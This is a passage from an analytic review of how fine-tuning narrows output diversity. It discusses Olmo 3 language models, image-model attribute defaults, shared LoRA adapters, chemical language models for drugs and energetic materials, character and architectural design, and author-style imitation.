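| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares, but in the same order: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP it gives 38%, which does not fit its tables. The two parts may have been swapped, since 38% is the share that comes from removing wrong programs. A comparison of program structure also suggests that correct MBPP programs became substantially less diverse. Their average structural distance, where 1 means no shared structure, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

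The HumanEval result is less reliable than the others. The base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its score for correct programs comes from few problems. For every task, a problem counted only if the model solved it at least twice, so the Instruct scores include harder problems than the base model's scores do.

Narrowing among correct answers matters to someone who uses voting, which means generating several answers and taking the most common one. On school mathematics, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both answered about 49% of questions correctly on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting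 added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for the Think model.

### Stories

Of the 15 tasks, the base model's outputs varied most in story writing, with a Vendi score of 6.9 out of 16. The final Think and Instruct models both scored 2.6. A language model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated both models' stories better than the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety, but the judge rated their stories better than the base model's only about half the time.

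These ratings do not measure how similar a model's stories are to each other, because the judge saw two stories at a time and never all 16 from one model. A reader who wants one good story would probably choose Think or Instruct, but their 16 stories contain fewer different ideas than the base model's. Some of the base model's variety came from poor writing, however. The base model is also easy to beat, because its developers had not yet given it the training that mainly teaches a model to follow requests.

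### Switching off visible reasoning

Writing out the reasoning could itself make the final answers more alike, for example by leading the model through the same steps each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so that the Think models answered immediately. This is a controlled experiment, unlike the comparison between lines, because the weights stay the same.

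They concluded that diversity did not return on any task. That is a fair summary for 12 of the 15 tasks. On those 12, the final Think model's average semantic diversity was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, compared with 0.313 for the base model. Accuracy fell by as much as 32 percentage points.

The three summary tasks are exceptions:

| Task | Diversity: base | Diversity: Think | Diversity: reasoning off | Preferred to reference summary: Think | Preferred to reference summary: reasoning off |
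|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (forum posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Much of this regained variety probably came from worse summaries. The test therefore supports the view that the narrowing is mostly in the weights. It does not support the paper's broader claim that no change at generation time can reverse it, because the paper tested only one such change on the fine-tuned models, switching off the reasoning. Conformative decoding, which uses the base model during generation, restored some variety in other models.

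### Other differences between the two lines

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different diversity losses at the first stage mainly to the number of sources the training answers came from. The biggest problem with this explanation is that the Instruct line started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of its diversity by then, and training on the Instruct data reduced that loss to 38%. The 38% therefore does not measure how much diversity the same data would have removed from the base model.

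The developers chose this order because it improved benchmark scores, according to their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). To check this, they also trained an intermediate Instruct model without the Think stage. Measuring that model's diversity would give a fairer comparison.

The Think and Instruct datasets differ in more than their number of sources. Mathematics makes up about 38% of the Think examples but 13% of the Instruct examples. About a tenth of the Instruct examples teach the model to use software tools. The Think data includes long reasoning, and many of its prompts appear up to 16 times with different responses. Any of these differences could affect how varied the final answers are.

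The Instruct sources may also have been less varied than the comparison suggests. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but *Olmo 3* says that the developers replaced answers from the two older models with new ones from GPT-4.1. Other models also contributed, including to the tool-use examples.

The developers had also mixed instructions and reasoning into the later part of the starting model's pre-training, which may have narrowed the model before the comparison began. They made the Think model by averaging the weights of two checkpoints, chosen using test scores and their own impressions. Each line is a single product of many such choices, so the 13 checkpoints are much weaker evidence than 13 independent training runs would be.

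Both datasets contain more than two million examples, so the comparison is evidence about homogeneous data and cannot show the effect of a small dataset. It also shows that a very large dataset does not guarantee varied outputs.

All the percentages are relative to the base model. The study did not measure how varied the teachers' answers to the same prompts were, so it does not show whether Think's answers were as varied as the teachers' or less so. Generating 16 answers per prompt from the teachers, in the same proportions as in the training data, would help settle this.

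### Default attributes in image models

Rassin and colleagues used GRADE, their entropy measure for attributes such as shape, on 12 image models released by 2024. They said an attribute had a default if one value appeared at least 80% of the time even though the prompt did not ask for it. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round. When they pooled images from several prompts, 39% to 56% of the attributes they tested had a default, depending on the model.

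To find out where the defaults come from, they examined three versions of Stable Diffusion whose training images were public. They collected captions that mentioned an object but not the attribute, such as "a cookie on a table", and measured the attribute in the training images paired with those captions. They then generated 20 new images from each caption.

| Model | Diversity of training images | Diversity of generated images | Correlation between frequencies |
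|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The generated images were about as varied as the training images, and their common attribute values were mostly the same. With new prompts, the correlations fell to between 0.61 and 0.72. On these attributes, the models had therefore not collapsed relative to their training data.

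Rassin and colleagues conclude that captions that omit obvious attributes cause the low diversity. The match between training and generated images makes this plausible, but they did not retrain a model with fuller captions to test it.

Larger models were less diverse, with a correlation of −0.7 between size and diversity, but Rassin and colleagues made no causal claim because the 12 models also differed in data and design. Models that more often left out the requested object also had higher diversity scores, which suggests that some of the loss of diversity in newer models comes from following prompts better.

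SDXL and SDXL-Turbo are more closely related, because the developers made Turbo by training SDXL to generate images in very few steps. Turbo's diversity for single prompts was 0.36, compared with 0.46 for SDXL. Because that training was meant to make the model faster, the comparison is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

### Publicly shared adapters

Publicly shared adapters would be the most direct evidence of how much narrow fine-tuning reduces variety in practice. Liu and colleagues report that by 2024 the website Civitai alone hosted more than 225,000 small fine-tuned additions to image models, 97% of them LoRA adapters. But no published study appears to have taken a large sample of adapters and measured how similar each one's outputs are to one another.

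Existing studies of shared adapters do not measure how varied the images from a single adapter are. *Stylus* (2024) collected 75,000 adapters and produced more varied images than standard Stable Diffusion 1.5 models by choosing different adapters for different images. This variety comes from switching adapters, so each adapter could still produce nearly the same image every time. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) measured how well sample images on Civitai matched the words that activate each adapter.

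*LoRAtorio* (2025) measured how far adapters move the base model's noise predictions. A deliberately overfitted adapter moved them two to three times as far as any normal one. Measuring this shift might help identify overtrained adapters, but a large shift could also come from a style the base model had never learned.

*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the question. It presents a method for identifying what an adapter was trained to draw when its uploader has not disclosed it. The method generates images from candidate prompts with and without the adapter, and rejects a prompt if the adapter's images are less alike than the base model's. This rule relies on the assumption that an adapter does not increase variety for its own subject. The assumption is plausible, but Qiu and colleagues did not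 survey shared adapters to test it.

A survey could measure narrowing relative to the base model fairly easily, by generating images from the same prompts and starting noise at adapter weights of 0 and 1. Explaining the differences between adapters would be harder. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a paper on content moderation, found detailed training records for fewer than a quarter of adapters. Liu and colleagues trained their own adapters because uploaders do not share the original images and use different settings.

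People may also discard adapters that keep producing the same picture instead of publishing them, so a survey of published adapters could underestimate how often narrow fine-tuning goes wrong. To judge whether the published ones are too narrow, researchers would need the training images and, ideally, other pictures from the same source. They could ask a sample of uploaders for both.

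## Case reports from chemistry, design and art

Researchers who write up a fine-tuning project usually describe the training data and what they wanted the model for, whereas people who share adapters online seldom describe the data. Readers of the research reports can therefore consider whether narrowing the model helped or hurt its intended use, although several of the researchers never measured how varied the outputs were.

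### Molecules written as text

A chemical language model writes a molecule one symbol at a time, much as an ordinary language model writes a sentence. In SMILES, the most common notation, benzene is written c1ccccc1, where the six c's are carbon atoms and the two 1s mark where the ring closes. The model has to learn this grammar, because a string with an unclosed ring or bracket does not describe a molecule.

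*Generating Focussed Molecule Libraries for Drug Discovery with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Segler, Kogej and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration of focusing a pre-trained generative model on a small dataset. The team pre-trained a recurrent network, a design that language models used before transformers, on 1.4 million molecules, then fine-tuned it on molecules known to be active against one biological target.

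They randomly split the molecules known to be active against the malaria parasite into 1,239 for training and 1,240 to hold out. They fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs and sampled from it after each one, which gave 128,256 different molecules. These included 28% of the held-out set, or about one match in every 370 molecules. Matches were about 67 times as common as without fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on only 100 molecules, the model generated 7% of the held-out set, and matches were 19 times as common as without fine-tuning.

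Few studies of fine-tuning test a model this directly against its target distribution. Narrowing the model's range helped, since chemists looking for malaria drugs have little use for the rest of what the base model can generate. Pre-training also helped. In a similar test with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, a pre-trained model fine-tuned on 50 molecules generated 2.5% of the 7,001 held-out molecules, while a network trained only on those 50 generated 285 molecules, none of which were in the held-out set.

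For a third target, a serotonin receptor, Segler and colleagues tracked how similar the outputs were to the 732 training molecules. The similarity increased as fine-tuning went on, although some dissimilar molecules still appeared. After four epochs, a separate classifier predicted that half of the outputs were active, compared with almost none before fine-tuning. The researchers recommend sampling after every epoch, instead of only at the end, to get molecules that are both focused and diverse.

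### Validity, uniqueness, novelty and internal diversity

Chemists usually describe the output of these models with four measures:

- Validity is the share of outputs that chemistry software can read as molecules.
- Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules left after removing duplicates.
- Novelty is the share of valid molecules that do not occur in the training data.
- Internal diversity is 1 minus the average similarity of the molecules to one another.

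For n molecules, internal diversity is

D = 1 − (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j T(x_i, x_j)

where T is the Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural fragments two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has ten fragments, another has eight and they share six, T is 6/12 = 0.5. The sum also compares each molecule with itself, so n completely different molecules score 1 − 1/n. Apart from this small correction, 1 − D is the collision probability with partial matches that Skobelev and colleagues used for computer programs.

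A model that generated the same new molecule 1,000 times would have perfect validity and novelty, but its uniqueness would be 0.001 and its internal diversity 0. If it generated 1,000 slight variations on that molecule, uniqueness would also be perfect and only internal diversity would be low. A model that generated random molecules could score well on all four metrics, because none of them measures closeness to the target.

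### Energetic materials

Salij, Ullberg and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Chemical Language Models for Energetic Materials Discovery*, adapted models built on drug-like molecules to explosives and similar materials, a field with much less data. They pre-trained on about 8 million molecules and fine-tuned on about 17,000 for 20 epochs. Their basic method retrained only the first and last transformer layers and the output layer. They compared it with a rank-8 LoRA adapter.

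They also compared two notations, SELFIES and GroupSELFIES. SELFIES is designed so that almost any string describes a valid molecule, and GroupSELFIES adds symbols for whole groups of atoms. The table gives the results for 5,000 molecules from each model.

| Notation | Model | Validity | Novelty | Difficulty of synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELFIES | Base | 0.999 | 0.998 | 4.63 |
| SELFIES | Basic fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.994 | 4.46 |
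| SELFIES | LoRA | 0.999 | 0.997 | 4.61 |
| GroupSELFIES | Base | 0.911 | 0.995 | 3.51 |
| GroupSELFIES | Basic fine-tuning | 0.931 | 0.973 | 3.35 |
| GroupSELFIES | LoRA | 0.929 | 0.990 | 3.46 |

Fine-tuning did not damage the models' grammar. With GroupSELFIES, the share of molecules already in the training data rose from 0.5% to 2.7% after basic fine-tuning, but only to 1.0% after LoRA. With SELFIES, the changes were barely larger than the variation between runs. Even the largest loss of novelty hardly matters to a chemist, because more than 97% of the molecules were still new.

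Salij and colleagues attribute LoRA's smaller loss to its fewer trained parameters. LoRA may also have fitted the data slightly less closely. With GroupSELFIES, the mean estimated detonation velocity rose from 3.3 to 4.2 km/s after basic fine-tuning and to 4.1 km/s with LoRA. These means cover only the few hundred molecules per model for which the calculation worked, so the difference between the two methods is uncertain.

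The study reports uniqueness and internal diversity only for the base models, so it does not show whether fine-tuning made the molecules more alike.

High internal diversity can be misleading. Raising the SELFIES base model's sampling temperature from 1 to 2 increased internal diversity from 0.820 to 0.943, but the molecules shrank from an average of 24 non-hydrogen atoms to 14 and became much harder to make. Validity fell only to 0.892, because SELFIES turns many faulty strings into valid but odd molecules.

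The researchers wanted unusually powerful materials, but many of the 17,000 training molecules have only modest predicted performance. The useful candidates were in the tail of this dataset, so a model that matches it well will mostly generate molecules with modest performance. The models accept target values for detonation pressure and velocity. When the researchers entered high values, the number of GroupSELFIES outputs above a high-performance threshold rose from 224 to 348 out of 5,000. Salij and colleagues suggest retraining repeatedly on the best candidates, or using reinforcement learning.

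### Natural products

Sakano, Furui and Ohue (2024), in *NPGPT*, fine-tuned two small language models on about 400,000 natural products, the compounds that living organisms make. The dataset covers one domain but is not small. They generated 100 million molecules with each model and compared them with an equally large set from an earlier recurrent network. The last two columns give the Fréchet distance to natural products, calculated from the embeddings of a network trained on molecules.

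| Model | Uniqueness | Novelty | Internal diversity | Distance before fine-tuning | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiles-gpt | 0.663 | 0.996 | 0.873 | 6.75 | 1.29 |
| ChemGPT | 0.939 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 29.01 | 14.28 |
| Earlier network | 0.753 | 0.998 | 0.885 | not reported | 1.79 |

ChemGPT did better overall than smiles-gpt on uniqueness, novelty and internal diversity, but its molecules were far from natural products, and Sakano and colleagues describe them as nearly random. About a third of the smiles-gpt outputs were repeats or invalid, but removing those still left some 66 million different molecules, which were much closer to what the researchers wanted.

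They suspect that the notation caused the difference, since smiles-gpt uses SMILES and ChemGPT uses SELFIES. However, they also trained ChemGPT at a tenth of the initial learning rate, so it may have learned less. They do not give the internal diversity of the natural products, so it is unclear whether 0.873 is too low, too high or about right.

### New characters for an existing family

An animation studio may want many more characters in a style that an artist has drawn only a few times. *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (Pascual, Sesma-Sara and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for this on five sets of 15 to 28 images: cartoon viruses, monsters, full-length people, busts of people, and line drawings of people, some with prosthetics.

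Ordinary DreamBooth ties the whole training set to one invented word. Pascual and colleagues gave each character its own word and added a shared word for the style. In the furniture maker's case, each photographed chair would have its own word as well as the shared word "velmo". To draw a new character, the user keeps the shared word and replaces the character's word with an unused word or a random embedding. The method uses LoRA and omits the base-model images that DreamBooth normally replays during training.

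The study measured style by the average similarity between generated and training images, using a version of CLIP trained to distinguish styles. For diversity, it took the standard deviation σ_i of each of the H numbers in the images' ordinary CLIP embeddings and calculated their geometric mean:

Diversity = (σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_H)^(1/H)

With full DreamBooth without LoRA, 87% to 100% of the output images were copies of training images. But the researchers used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for every method, which is 20 times the highest rate that Yeh and colleagues used for native fine-tuning in the LyCORIS study. A lower rate might have led to much less copying.

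Comparing the two LoRA versions is more informative. The table shows their diversity and six professional artists' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well each image fitted the family. "Several words" is the better of two versions of the new method.

| Set | Diversity: one word | Diversity: several words | Rating: one word | Rating: several words | Rating: originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 0.344 | 0.274 | 2.77 | 3.89 | 4.29 |
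| Monsters | 0.290 | 0.228 | 2.40 | 3.62 | 4.25 |
| People, full length | 0.273 | 0.242 | 2.89 | 3.56 | 4.71 |
| People, busts | 0.295 | 0.266 | 2.29 | 3.82 | 4.30 |
| Line drawings | 0.304 | 0.286 | 2.53 | 4.45 | 4.25 |

The new method's images were less varied in every set, but the artists thought they fitted much better. A group of 135 students agreed, ranking the new method just behind the original drawings and well ahead of the one-word version in 3,920 pairwise comparisons. For the line drawings, both groups placed it above the originals, although the artists' result rests on only about 15 ratings per method.

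Most of the lost diversity seems to come from leaving out the replayed images. When Pascual and colleagues restored them and kept the separate words, diversity for the monsters was 0.277, close to that of the one-word version. But more of the images were unusable. Among the busts, for example, the share rose from 0.75% without replay to 14.4% with it. Many of the one-word version's defective images resembled the replayed ones, so part of its diversity came from drifting towards the base model's usual pictures. Replay helps protect the model's other styles, which is of little benefit to a studio that needs only one.

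Pascual and colleagues conclude that the lower diversity did not reduce the variety people perceived. Their study can't show this, because participants judged only how well one or two images fitted the family. A model that drew nearly the same good monster every time could have received the same ratings. Asking the artists to judge 20 monsters together would have tested variety.

### Façades and bridges

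In *Applying LoRA to Stable Diffusion for Architectural Facade Design Generation*, Park, Hong and colleagues trained an SDXL adapter on images of modern buildings and used it to turn three simple block models into finished façades. Eleven architects and graduate students gave the three designs average scores of 7.25, 5.75 and 8.25 out of 10. The paper includes pictures made with and without the adapter but reports only one set of scores for each building, so the scores do not measure how much the adapter helped.

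Park and colleagues describe the designs as diverse but did not measure diversity, and three façades, each for a different block and prompt, could hardly show it. They also write that the narrow dataset probably limited the range of façades. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing many façades for the same block from adapters trained on narrower and broader datasets.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Aided design of bridge aesthetics based on Stable Diffusion fine-tuning*, used an even narrower dataset of 20 photographs of one bridge, the Coral Bridge in Qingdao. They imagined a client who likes this bridge and wants a new one in a similar style but with a different shape. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with four methods, including DreamBooth and LoRA, and call the resulting bridges "unconstrained and imaginative".

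Zhang and colleagues present some of the generated images for each method as evidence, but did not measure diversity, check for copies or show what the base model produces from the same prompts. The training photographs show one bridge from several viewpoints, so they don't show how a related bridge might differ. Any variety in shape had to come from the base model, and fitting the photographs more closely would work against the client's request. Photographs of several bridges by the same designer would suit the purpose better.

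### An author's complete works

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had a language model describe what happens in each, and trained the copy to write each excerpt from its description. An 80,000-word novel yields roughly 120 to 320 examples, so these datasets were narrow mainly because each came from a single author.

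For comparison, 28 writers from leading university writing programmes imitated the same authors. Three language models without fine-tuning also imitated them, prompted with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the style. The writers and 516 general readers then compared pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. An odds ratio above 1 means they favoured the AI text.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
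|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

The trained writers strongly preferred human imitations to those by the prompted AI, but they preferred the fine-tuned AI's imitations to the human ones. The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is not fully controlled, since the prompted texts came from three models and covered 50 authors, but the differences are large. Fine-tuning also made the texts much harder to recognise as AI writing, with detectors flagging 3% of them compared with 97% of the prompted texts.

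The models did not succeed by copying. Chakrabarty and colleagues had excluded from the training data the passages that the human writers were imitating, and they found no verbatim copying in the generated excerpts. A measure of shared word order, which would be 1 for identical texts, ranged from 0.16 to 0.23.

Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, so the comparison cannot show how varied its outputs were. The prompt also described the characters and events in detail, so a model with a narrow range of ideas could still do well. Someone who asked the same model for ten story openings in the author's style might find them repetitive. The improvement from fine-tuning did not correlate with the size of an author's corpus, but a model fine-tuned on only a few books might still be more repetitive.

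### What counts as success

A chemist can generate a million molecules, discard the duplicates and test the most promising, so repetition mostly wastes computing time, unless the model fails to generate the useful molecules at all. A studio needs each character to be recognisable as part of the family but different from the rest, so both specialisation and diversity matter. The readers in the writing experiment compared single excerpts, so repetition across excerpts could not affect their choice.

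| Case | What counted as success | Main comparison | Variety between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segler and colleagues | Finding known active molecules | Held-out molecules | Counted different molecules |
| Salij and colleagues | New, high-performing molecules | Base model | Base models only |
| Sakano and colleagues | Likeness to natural products | Natural-product database | Measured |
| Pascual and colleagues | New characters that fit the family | Original drawings | Measured |
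| Park and colleagues | Façades that fit the design brief | Three designs with each other | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | New bridges in a similar style | None | Not measured |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Readers' preference | Human imitations | Not measured |

Success in one row does not imply success in another. The natural-product model that produced the most repeats came closest to its target, and the character method with the lower diversity received the better ratings. Both may still have narrowed their output in a way that would be a serious fault in a tool for generating ideas.

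### Selected outputs and missing controls

Choosing which images to show can hide a severe loss of variety. Suppose the furniture maker's adapter draws nearly the same chair 95% of the time. Among 200 images, about ten will be exceptions, enough to fill a page with ten different chairs. The page would show that the adapter can draw them, but not how rarely it does. Publishing every image from 50 consecutive random seeds would avoid this.

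Selection can also make a weak method look better. Pascual and colleagues removed copies, duplicates and defective images before showing the rest to the public and the artists. For the busts, they reported removing 60% of the one-word version's images but fewer than 1% of the new method's. The ratings therefore understate the new method's advantage for someone who has to sort through everything a model produces.

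Sakano and colleagues calculated how well 1,000 randomly chosen molecules might bind to a protein involved in cancer, then showed the ten with the best scores. Selection is often part of a chemist's work and is reasonable when looking for drug candidates, but the ten do not represent the other 990. Larger molecules also tended to get better scores, so the ranking may partly reflect size.

The design studies included no pictures from the base model, which might have produced equally imaginative bridges without fine-tuning. They also had no held-out work by the same artist or architect for comparison. The original drawings in the character study are only a partial substitute, because the models were trained on them.
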